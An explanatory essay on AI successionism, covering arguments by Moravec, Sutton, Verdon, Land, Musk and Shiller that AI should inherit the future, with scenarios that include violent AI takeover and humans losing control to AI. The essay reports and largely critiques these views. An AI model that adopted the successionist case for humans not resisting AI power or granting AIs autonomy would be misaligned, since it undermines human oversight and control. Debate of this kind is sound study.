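# Human descendants or posthuman successors: who should inherit the future?

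## What exactly is the disagreement about?

The disagreement is about what ought to come after present-day humans. Some technologists and philosophers hold that humanity should welcome artificial or otherwise posthuman beings as its heirs, even if no biological humans remain. Their opponents hold that it is permissible for people to prefer that their own kind continue, and some hold that it is obligatory.

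A choice between two futures shows what divides the two sides. Suppose someone can decide what the world will be like in 2150. In one future, several billion people live on Earth, including her great-grandchildren. They live about as well as people in a prosperous country do now. They fall ill, quarrel, raise children and die at around ninety. In the other, there are no humans. Everyone freely decided to have no more children, the last people died of old age, and the world passed to conscious beings that humans had built. These beings never go hungry, live for thousands of years, enjoy their lives far more than humans do and treat one another better.

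In the example, neither future comes about by killing anyone, and the built beings are, by assumption, conscious and happy. Two people can accept this and still choose differently, because one cares only about how well the lives go and the other thinks it also matters whose lives they are. A third person may reject the choice and say that the great-grandchildren should themselves become the happier, longer-lived beings.

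### Descendants and successors

Descendants are future beings linked by reproduction to people alive now, whether or not they have been altered. The great-grandchildren in the example would be descendants even if doctors had edited their genes. Successors are whatever beings later hold humanity's place in the world, whether or not they descend from humans. The built beings are successors but not descendants, while heavily altered great-grandchildren could be both.

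Writers on the subject often use "descendants" and "successors" interchangeably. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why successionist views spread, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec calling future machines "our progeny" and the computer scientist Richard Sutton likening AI to children who "grow into their own beings". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Newly built machines are human descendants only figuratively.

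Successors can arrive by transformation or by replacement. In transformation, humans or their children become the successors through enhancement, merger with machines or uploading (running a person's mind on a computer). In replacement, newly built beings, such as autonomous AIs, take the place of humans. Altman's 2017 post describes both possibilities. Humanity could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to a larger one), or it could find a way to merge with the machines. Either route may lead to posthumans, beings whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human, whatever they are made of.

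### Two meanings of "humanity"

Two people who both oppose human extinction may want opposite things, because "humanity" has a narrow and a wide meaning.

In the narrow sense, humanity means only *Homo sapiens*. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a reference page of the effective altruism community, defines its subject as the destruction of all members of the species. In the wide sense, humanity also includes any suitable heirs of *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes two versions of the wide definition in *‘Humanity’*. Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of the study of existential risk, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, asks readers to include any "new kinds of moral agents" to which humans may give rise. Ord's condition is stricter, since a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and an intelligent being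 might not be. The two meanings can appear on the same page, as when the EA Forum entry goes straight from its narrow definition to Ord's classification of catastrophes, although Ord's own definition is wide.

An example from Salon (2023) illustrates the difference. People genetically engineer themselves, and within one or two generations a new species of posthumans exists. Its members do not age, and some have connected their brains to the internet. Later the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. This is human extinction on the narrow meaning, but on the wide meaning humanity has survived in a different form. Salon calls this "terminal" extinction, because the species is gone, but not "final" extinction, because it left a successor.

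Even those who use the wide meaning of "humanity" need not consider its survival a good outcome. Finneron-Burns points out that Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if a small human population lived on in misery, although humanity would still exist by his definition. Her own definition differs from both of the usual ones. By "humanity" she means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She therefore thinks humanity would end if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, or if a disaster left only a few survivors who could never rebuild, even though *Homo sapiens* would still exist in both cases. By the same definition, humanity would end if uploads or AIs replaced humans, even if the machines could do everything that humans did.

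People also disagree about which meaning to use. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of human extinction, argues that the wide meaning misleads the public.

### Four scenarios

Many disagreements about who should inherit the future turn out to be about killing, consent or descent. We can use four fixed cases to vary these separately. In all four, *Homo sapiens* comes to an end, and the heirs are conscious and live better lives than any present human.

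| Scenario | What happens | Killing | Consent | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slow enhancement | Over many generations parents improve their children's genes, a little each time, until nobody belongs to *Homo sapiens* any longer | None | Parents agree to each step; the children cannot | Unbroken |
| B. Mass uploading | Within one generation everyone moves their mind to a computer, in a process that destroys the brain | Depends on whether the upload is the same person | Everyone agrees | No births link the uploads to the people they came from |
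| C. Peaceful inheritance | People stop having children, die of old age and leave the world to newly built AIs | None | Everyone then alive agrees | None |
| D. Violent takeover | Newly built AIs kill all humans and take their place | Everyone | None | None |

A and B are cases of transformation, while C and D are cases of replacement. C and D both end with the same AIs in possession of the same planet, and differ only in how that happens. Someone who objects to D but not to C is therefore objecting to the killing and the lack of consent. Someone who objects to both has a further objection.

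The consent in A is unusual because each parent decides about one child, and nobody ever decides that the species should end. Each generation differs so little from the one before that it may be impossible, even afterwards, to identify the last member of *Homo sapiens*.

Whether anyone is killed in B depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Bostrom describes a successful upload as preserving the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. People who think this is all survival requires will count no deaths, while those who think the upload is a very good copy will count one for every person who went through the process. It is also unclear whether an upload counts as a descendant, because a person can't be her own descendant and a copy wasn't born to anyone. Some writers place uploads outside the human species, and The Nation calls them "digital posthumans".

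Scenario C assumes that everyone agrees, which no real population would do on a matter like this. The assumption isolates the question of whether the end of humans is bad in itself. If one couple wanted children and others stopped them, the case would be partly about coercion.

Whether a scenario counts as extinction depends on how humanity is defined. Under the narrow definition, all four do. Under Bostrom's, none does, not even D, because AIs that kill everyone on Earth are still intelligent and come from Earth. Under Ord's, whether D counts depends on whether the AIs are moral agents. Under Finneron-Burns's, B, C and D are the end of humanity, but A is unclear because the definition does not specify how much a body can change and still be human.

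Losing control differs from all of these. Humans might live on for thousands of years, have children and stay exactly as they are while AI systems make every important decision. A handover, in which humans give up these decisions voluntarily, involves neither transformation nor replacement. People often don't make clear in public statements which of the three they mean. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humans. But the sentence is compatible with humans dying out, merging into the machines, or living on in a world that machines run.

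### Transhumanism, critical posthumanism and AI successionism

People use "posthumanism" for at least three positions, and somebody can hold any one of them while rejecting the others.

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to surpass their biological limits, for instance by slowing ageing, raising intelligence or uploading their minds. Transhumanists hope that people, or their children, will become posthuman, but this does not by itself imply that anyone who stays unenhanced should disappear.

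Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that questions "the human" as a privileged category. None of the writers discussed here calls for replacing people. Part of the school's background is Michel Foucault's remark in *The Order of Things* (1966) that man is "an invention of recent date" and perhaps near its end, which opens The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*. Foucault meant the modern concept of "man", which can go out of use without anybody dying. Donna Haraway, in *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to represent how weak the boundaries are that people draw between humans, animals and machines. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), traced how engineers and scientists came to think of information as separable from bodies, and cited Moravec's proposal to move minds into computers as an example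 of the thinking she was resisting. Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), criticised the humanist ideal of "Man" for making a particular sort of European male the measure of everyone else.

*Human Retrospective*, a piece on the website of the critical theorist Stefan Herbrechter, is written as a dictionary entry in which "human" is an obsolete word for a member of an extinct species. A newcomer who doesn't know its background could mistake it for a successionist text.

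AI successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that we should welcome its takeover. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel defines successionists as people who regard AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and think it wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values. They would give AIs the world even if humans went extinct as a result. Torres quotes this definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) and distinguishes successionism from transhumanism by lineage. In Torres's account, transhumanists want posthumans who are "extensions of us", whereas successionists would accept autonomous AIs, built from scratch, that displace humans as an invasive species displaces the animals of an island.

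Torres also uses a broader term, pro-extinctionism, for any view on which the end of *Homo sapiens* would be better than its survival. The term includes the views of people who want no successors, such as pessimists who think life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing. Among people who do want posthumans, Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans would live alongside them, from a "replacement view", on which ordinary humans would disappear. Torres's "replacement" is broader than the replacement route, because it also covers enhanced humans crowding out the unenhanced.

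### "Team Human"

People who want present humanity to continue and keep its agency often call themselves Team Human, a label that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff popularized. In a Big Think video, Rushkoff traces it to a panel discussion with a well-known transhumanist, who argued that humans would have to pass the torch of evolution to digital successors and should stay around only as long as the computers needed them. Rushkoff objected that people are weird and quirky and deserve a place in the digital future. When the transhumanist replied that Rushkoff was only saying so because he was human, Rushkoff decided, "I'm on Team Human."

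In Shareable's report of a talk Rushkoff gave on his book, he first answers "guilty as charged". In a talk that Worth published, he attributes the objection to "a singularity person like Kurzweil", meaning Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for forecasting a "singularity" in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. All three versions come from Rushkoff himself.

The label "Team Human" at first had as much to do with economics as with the fate of the species. Rushkoff (2016) used it in *Team Human*, his announcement of a podcast of that name, for people who want to "start optimizing the economy for human prosperity". His list of members included debt activists and an organiser of cooperatives. MIT Media Lab's *MLTalks with Douglas Rushkoff* (2019) describes the book that followed in 2019 as a manifesto in 100 statements, built on the claim that humans are essentially social.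 In the video, Rushkoff says the team has nothing against algorithms and opposes only "those who want to get rid of the humans".

Torres uses the label more narrowly in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, for people who oppose any posthuman being that would replace or marginalise *Homo sapiens* within the next few centuries or millennia. A transhumanist who wants everyone to have the option of uploading might fit Rushkoff's definition, but probably not Torres's.

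### Four terms from moral philosophy

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. A dog has moral status because hurting it wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a car wrongs only the car's owner. One can ask whether a proposed successor would have moral status and, if so, whether it would have less than a human, as much, or more.

Partiality means giving extra weight to those with whom one has a special relationship, as parents do with their own children. Truthdig quotes Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads a movement for faster AI development called effective accelerationism, describing a series of such loyalties: family, tribe, nation and then "team human". Critics call loyalty to "team human" speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made this accusation against someone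 who challenged his hopes for digital life.

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of welfare, regardless of who has that welfare or what species they are. Ten beings with a welfare of 8 each have a total of 80, and twenty beings with a welfare of 5 each have a total of 100, so the total view ranks the outcome with twenty beings higher.

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from what it produces or how anyone uses it. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value. In his account, respecting a thing's final value does not require wanting more things of its kind. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can wish to preserve without wishing for another. She adds that humanity is more like a forest, because its members die and it lasts only if new ones replace them.

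## Why do some technologists say that machines are the next step in evolution?

The claim that machines are the next step in evolution combines a forecast with a judgement. The forecast is that intelligent machines will take over from humans much as humans came to dominate other animals. The judgement is that people should welcome this, or at least not try to prevent it. Several prominent computer scientists have held both views since the 1980s, often without separating them.

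### Moravec, Minsky and Schmidhuber

Hans Moravec gave the claim its best-known early form in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed a model from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. On this hypothesis, carbon-based molecules began as helpers of the crystals, copied themselves better, and eventually replaced them. Cairns-Smith called this a "genetic takeover", and Moravec thought a second one had begun. Genes once carried nearly everything one generation passed to the next. Humans added culture, which now carries far more, but culture has always needed human brains to hold it and human hands to act on it. When machines can do both, culture can go on without genes or people.

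In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, Moravec calls himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". He is cheerful because he thinks of the machines as children, and parents expect their children to outlive them and don't usually regard this as a defeat. The comparison is imperfect because most parents also hope for grandchildren, whereas Moravec expects the human line to end. *Mind Children* also describes how people could become machines instead of being replaced by them. A robot surgeon would work through a patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a simulation until the whole mind ran on a computer.

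Moravec also tried to predict when the change would happen. He estimated that a computer would need ten trillion calculations per second to match a human brain, and that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, but nothing like a human mind ran on it, and the public could not hold an ordinary conversation with a program until about twenty years later. Computing speed grew even faster than Moravec expected, but he could not predict from that trend when anyone would find out how to make machines learn well.

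In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 article for *Scientific American*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues from human limits such as aging and slow learning. He cites an estimate that people store about two bits of information per second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would still not fill a compact disc. Minsky proposes repairing the brain and later replacing its parts with better artificial ones. He answers his title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children", by which he mostly means that people will turn into the robots.

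Minsky adds a moral reason. He writes that humans owe their minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that it is our job to see that this work does not go to waste. This argument is weak. The creatures were not working towards anything, so stopping would not frustrate any plan of theirs. A person who did feel obliged to them could also meet that obligation by keeping humanity going.

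Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the broadest view of the three. In a passage that Truthdig quotes, he says that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and that there is beauty in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe towards higher complexity. He has said in interviews that most AIs will leave for space, where most of the energy and material is, and will be more interested in one another than in humans. He does not predict a war. Schmidhuber mainly offers consolation for humans losing their place, and people could accept it without thinking that the change is a gain.

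### Sutton's argument from the ages of the universe

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He set out his case for succession in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Put together, his argument is roughly this:

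1. The universe goes through great ages. Dust gave way to stars, and the planets around stars gave rise to living things, which copy themselves. Now an age of designed things is beginning.
2. Humans are living things that have become designers. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers understand what they make and can therefore change it quickly.
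3. Design taken to its limit produces things that can themselves design, which means intelligent machines.
4. Nobody can stop this from happening, and the most intelligent beings end up with the power, so succession to AI is inevitable.
5. Therefore people should not resist succession. They should prepare for it and take pride in it.

Sutton thinks succession is inevitable for four reasons, according to notes on the interview, *the bitter lesson and the era of experience*. He argues that humanity has no unified way to stop AI development, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will then probably build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent systems will gain influence over the rest. The notes add that the heirs may be either digital intelligences or humans who have augmented themselves with AI.

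This qualification makes the forecast easier to satisfy, because either transformation or replacement would fulfill it. The four reasons support only a shift in power, since humans could lose most of their influence and still survive and have descendants. Sutton needs another reason to support his warning, also in Truthdig, that AIs might "displace us from existence".

He does not seem to think the difference matters much. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people with such views want to gamble with humanity's future, and that he thought "this should be criminalized".

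### Nick Land and effective accelerationism

The British philosopher Nick Land reached a more extreme position through economics in the 1990s. He argued that competition rewards whatever makes production faster, more automated and more intelligent, and that people who pursue profit serve this process whether they intend to or not. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of human resources.

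The philosopher Vincent Lê wrote about Land in Aeon in June 2026. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises Lê as saying that Land thinks capitalism is uniquely suited both to make humans extinct and to create a superintelligence. Mind Matters (2026) quotes Lê as saying that Land finds something joyous in his own line that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land cares more about an inhuman knowledge of reality than about improving people's lives, and thinks people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Science and Culture Today and Mind Matters are both hostile to Land and belong to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design.

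Land welcomes this future because he values knowledge above everyone who might have it. He does not claim that it would be good for anyone, so readers who don't share his value will find only an alarming forecast in his work. Lê distinguishes Land from later accelerationists, some of whom want technology to revive conservative human traditions.

Guillaume Verdon helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its supporters, who include the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, have made conflicting statements about whether humans have a place in the future they want.

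Truthdig collects several denials that e/acc is anti-human. Tan posted that e/acc "is not 'replace humans with robots'" and that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. An issue of the movement's newsletter answers "Do you want to get rid of humans?" with a plain no, and lists human flourishing among e/acc's core values. Andreessen has suggested that the "techno-capital machine", his term for technology and markets together, may be the most pro-human thing there is.

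Other statements in Truthdig suggest the opposite. A different issue of the newsletter describes e/acc as not "human-centric" and calls consciousness good as long as it flourishes. In December 2022, somebody asked Verdon whether the consciousness e/acc hopes to preserve has to be human. He replied that it does not, and that he was personally working on moving it into "inorganic matter". He later said on a podcast that humans are not adapted to life on other planets, so "some other form of life" will travel to the stars.

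Torres suggests the denials might be marketing. They could also be sincere, because a person can want humans to flourish on Earth and not mind whether the beings that settle other planets are human. Their sincerity matters less than what e/acc's supporters would do if the two aims conflicted. Tan expects more humans, so he would have a reason to slow down if AI threatened them, but someone satisfied with any flourishing consciousness would have no such reason, provided the machines were conscious and doing well.

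### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

Verdon looks for the movement's foundations in physics, his own field. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with another pseudonymous author, contains an argument that we can set out in six steps:

1. When an outside source drives energy through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of the energy and give it off as heat.
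2. Living things are forms of this kind. So are civilisations, and intelligence makes them better at finding and using energy.
3. The universe is therefore biased towards futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People ought to go along with this bias, which the document calls the "will of the universe".
5. Machine minds can spread further and use more energy than biological ones.
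6. So people should develop AI as fast as they can, without insisting that the minds of the future be human.

The opening step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the tendency "dissipative adaptation". England built on an established result, the fluctuation theorem that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. For a small system whose surroundings have a temperature T, the theorem compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

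P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the process releases into the surroundings, and k is a constant that converts the temperature, T, into energy. A change that gives off a lot of heat is hard to undo. If Q is ten times kT, for example, the process is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse.

England then asked which of two outcomes is more likely. In his equations, this depends on how much work the system absorbs on the way to each outcome, how much energy each outcome has, and how easily the system can get there. An outcome that takes in and gives off more energy is more likely only if the other factors don't outweigh that advantage. Jordan Horowitz and England (2017) simulated networks of chemical reactions, and some of the networks settled into states that drew unusually large amounts of energy from outside. Physicists disagree about how much of biology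 such results explain.

Verdon's claim about civilisations goes well beyond this. The equations describe small physical systems, and nobody has derived the growth of an economy from them. Even for living things, they do not imply that using more energy is an advantage. An earlier paper by England, *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), gives a minimum for the heat that a bacterium must release to divide, but a bacterium that uses less energy may well outgrow one that uses more when food is short. Things without intelligence also dissipate large amounts of energy. A forest fire releases within hours the energy that the trees stored over decades, and the Sun gives off some twenty trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses.

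The inference from this bias to what people ought to do is even weaker. The universe has no will, and banning AI is as consistent with thermodynamics as racing to build it. If Verdon means that people should strengthen the tendency, he has to explain why it is worth strengthening. A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that if someone's mathematics ranks a uniform cloud of gas as the most valuable thing possible, we should distrust the mathematics.

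Verdon could answer that he values consciousness and civilisation, and treats energy use as a rough measure of how far they have advanced. That view is more attractive, but it means his values no longer come from physics. The LessWrong commenter also points out that a successionist need not maximise any quantity. People might want AIs to take over simply because the AIs they know seem compassionate and intelligent, and the failure of the thermodynamic argument wouldn't count against their view.

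### Does "do not resist" follow from "inevitable"?

Sutton moves from a trend to inevitability, and from there to advice. Each move needs its own support.

The long trend towards complexity is a poor basis for a forecast. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that evolution has no general drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so the only room for change was towards greater complexity, and over time a few complex organisms appeared. Most organisms are still bacteria, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. Sutton's ages of the universe are an even smaller sample, since each is known to have happened only once.

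His four reasons make a better case. No world government exists to stop AI development, but countries have restrained technologies without one. After signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. AI also depends on very few companies. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their production, according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026). A few governments could slow AI development considerably if they agreed to.

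In Sutton's defence, industry found good substitutes for the ozone chemicals, and a restraint on AI would have to last. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody broke it, the chance of it failing would be about 63% within a century and over 99% within five centuries. But this makes succession inevitable only in the very long run. Someone who wants their great-grandchildren to live in a human world in 2150 would benefit greatly from a restraint that lasted two hundred years. The yearly risk could also fall as governments learned to enforce the rules.

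The claim that the most intelligent beings end up with power is also less certain than it looks. Truthdig compares humans under superintelligent machines with chimpanzees under humans, but among humans, the most intelligent people seldom govern. Intelligence seems to bring power when the gap is very large and the more intelligent party wants power, and what AIs want will depend partly on how people build them.

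Even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that it is good. Death is inevitable too, and few people conclude that it must therefore be good. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's ally, applied the point to evolution in an 1893 lecture, arguing that ethical progress depends on fighting the cosmic process, not on imitating it.

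Sutton's list of ages appears to rise from dust to minds, but it does not fill the gap, because more ages will follow. In something like a hundred trillion years the last ordinary stars will burn out, and if every age were better than the one before, a dark universe would be better than one with designers in it. To avoid this conclusion, Sutton would have to say what makes an age good, such as understanding or happiness. Those things would then be the reason to welcome AI, whatever its place in the sequence. Sutton has also called succession "beyond good and bad", as Truthdig reports, which is hard to reconcile with taking pride in it. In the interview with Patel he treats it as a choice whether people see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying, which would mean that people who choose horror have not made a mistake.

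The advice not to resist resembles what ancient philosophers called the lazy argument. According to this argument, if a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he need not call one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that calling the doctor may be part of how the man recovers. What people do about AI may likewise determine when succession happens, who the heirs are and whether anybody dies. Slow enhancement, peaceful inheritance and violent takeover would all be forms of succession, so someone certain that one of them will happen would still have good reason to resist a violent takeover.

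There is also little point in telling people not to resist succession unless resistance could succeed, in which case succession is not inevitable, or a failed attempt would do harm. The second possibility gives Sutton a better argument. If people try to keep powerful machines down and fail, they may turn possible friends into enemies. That is a good reason to be careful about how one resists, but it depends on how AIs would react to being held back, not on the ages of the universe.

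People might be entitled to refuse the outcome even if it would be good, just as a homeowner may stay in their house when another family would be far happier there.

### Should the less intelligent accept losing out?

Sutton forecasts that the most intelligent systems will gain influence over the rest, which raises the question of whether the less intelligent should accept losing out. This question is hard for anyone who thinks that machines should inherit the world because they are more intelligent, since the same principle would seem to apply among humans. Hardly anyone believes that people with low test scores should make way for people with high ones. In the twentieth century several governments forcibly sterilised people they judged to be of low intelligence, and most people now regard this as a serious wrong.

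Sutton's position is most defensible as a claim about how power changes hands, not about who deserves to live. Some of his remarks fit this reading. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a University of Toronto event in 2023 that granting autonomy to advanced AIs may one day be desirable and even necessary. On this reading, he is asking humans to give up first place but keep their homes and lives, much as a company's founders might willingly hand it to more capable successors.

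This is a reasonable request, but it doesn't justify never resisting. Retired founders are safe because laws and courts prevent their successors from taking whatever they like. Comparable protection against superintelligent machines would require limits on what the machines can do, and somebody to enforce them. The reading also conflicts with Sutton's remark about AIs displacing us from existence, which would be a much greater loss than giving up first place. Most importantly, if change has to be voluntary, people must be free to refuse it. Sutton can argue that refusing would be unwise, but he can't also argue that people are wrong to resist when somebody ignores their refusal.

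### Musk and the biological bootloader

Elon Musk has made much the same forecast for twelve years, but his attitude to it appears to have changed. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis quotes the post and traces his worry to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would keep humanity going if disaster struck the Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there.

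Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim that AI should benefit humanity. Truthdig quotes a later post in which he described the real battle as "between the extinctionists and the humanists", and says he counts himself among the humanists. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be a biological bootloader, this time without saying that he hoped otherwise. In a post on 5 October 2026, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for such a bootloader.

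Several well-known readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines", as Torres reports. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's AI company xAI, said Musk was claiming that people are building a "successor species". In its "rough translation", Mother Jones said humanity would fulfil its cosmic purpose by building AI that tramples everyone on its way to colonising the universe. The magazine asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and got no immediate response.

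On the day of the post, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave it a milder reading, reporting that Musk had recast his old warning while continuing to voice concern about the risks of AI. The metaphor is consistent with this reading because, as Davis had explained that March, a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up; the program just has nothing left to do. When Sam Altman used the same image in 2017, he had the bootloader "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", according to The Nation, but Musk's post does not include that ending.

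His later interviews also suggest that he doesn't want machines to replace humans. In a conversation that month with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk said that he could not imagine humans staying in control once there was a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and added, "So I hope the AI is nice to us," according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). That hope assumes that humans will still exist. In December he told Tablet magazine that he wants a future in which both humanity and AI develop, as reported in Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). In the same interview he said that people should try to give AI the American values of freedom of thought and action, and suggested that humans might serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence, according to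 Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026).

Musk gave these interviews after the criticism, so he may have been softening what he had said. Even so, they make it less likely that he meant machines would replace humans. He describes humans losing control but living on, dependent on the goodwill of far more powerful machines. In his 2014 post, he treated that prospect as a misfortune. In 2026 he still expects it and still hopes the machines will be kind, but he now counts their spread through the galaxy as a success.

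## If successors would live better lives, should we make way for them?

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can build artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives, humanity should replace itself with them. Shiller starts from what people owe to future generations, whereas Sutton, Verdon and Musk start from a forecast that machines will come to dominate the world.

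### Shiller's argument

We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. People will be able to build artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally.
3. They will be able to leave out much of what makes human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
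4. Land, energy, materials and effort are limited, and artificial beings would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Humanity can die out in relative comfort, so the cost to living people is low.
6. Therefore, once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller calls the first step the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from a claim that is easier to accept, that it would be wrong to gain a little now by making life much worse for future generations, for instance by continuing to heat the climate. It is hard to explain why this is wrong, because a major policy change affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, the people living on a hot planet would be different people from those who would have lived on a cool one. If their lives are worth living, the policy has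 not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Anyone who still thinks the policy is wrong seems to be comparing the well-being of one possible population with that of another. Shiller argues that if this comparison gives us a reason not to choose the worse-off population, it also gives us a reason to choose the better-off one.

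An opponent could say that damaging the future is worse than failing to improve it. Shiller answers that this distinction requires a baseline, and that none is obvious when the whole course of the future depends on the choice. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, hardly any would be allowed. This second point shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. Someone could give benefits half the weight of harms and still approve of most policies.

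The second step assumes that machines can be conscious, which many people doubt, and Shiller argues for it only briefly. He rules out force and suicide as means of bringing about human extinction. Instead, each generation could have artificial children in place of biological ones, or humanity could shrink gradually until nobody was left. This is the peaceful inheritance of scenario C. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to bring this about. He would not stop anyone from having children, and says only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do.

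Shiller also considers improving humans until their lives are as good as the machines'. He thinks this would probably be harder than starting from scratch, since nobody designed the human body to be easy to repair, and even a perfected human would need food and space. To the objection that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile, he replies that people could build the right amount of both into their successors, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already given humans the ideal amount. He points out that nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that financial security will mean more to them later.

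### The argument in numbers

Shiller does not commit himself to the total view, on which an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, but that view leads to a similar conclusion. A numerical example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans with a lifetime welfare of 8 each or 50 billion artificial beings with a lifetime welfare of 16 each, where a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Replacing the humans would raise total welfare from 80 billion to 800 billion, because each artificial being uses a fifth of the resources a human does and has twice the welfare.

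The table changes one assumption at a time. Totals are in billions.

| Assumption changed | Humans only | Artificial beings only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 800 |
| Each artificial being needs as many resources as a human | 80 | 160 |
| Artificial beings live only as well as humans (welfare 8) | 80 | 400 |
| They live a quarter as well (welfare 2) | 80 | 100 |
| They live a tenth as well (welfare 0.8) | 80 | 40 |
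| There is only a 5% chance that they are conscious | 80 | 40 (expected) |

The total view favours replacing humanity whenever artificial beings produce more welfare per unit of resources, even if each of them lives much worse than a human. In the row where they live a quarter as well, humanity should, on this view, give way to what *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics for a future with AI, calls a "sprawling, barely happy AI population". Shiller's conclusion does not cover that case, because he requires the successors' lives to be significantly better than ours.

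Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion that humans should be replaced, because average welfare also doubles in the first row. Views that give extra weight to the badly off favour the artificial beings in that row too, since every one of them is better off than every human.

The table assumes that each human takes up resources that artificial beings could use. Suppose instead that a shortage of chips limits the artificial beings to 50 billion, and that 10 billion humans could live alongside them without taking anything they need. The total with both populations would be 880 billion, so on the total view, humans should stay. The successors' better lives are a reason to create them, but not a reason for humans to disappear unless there isn't room for both.

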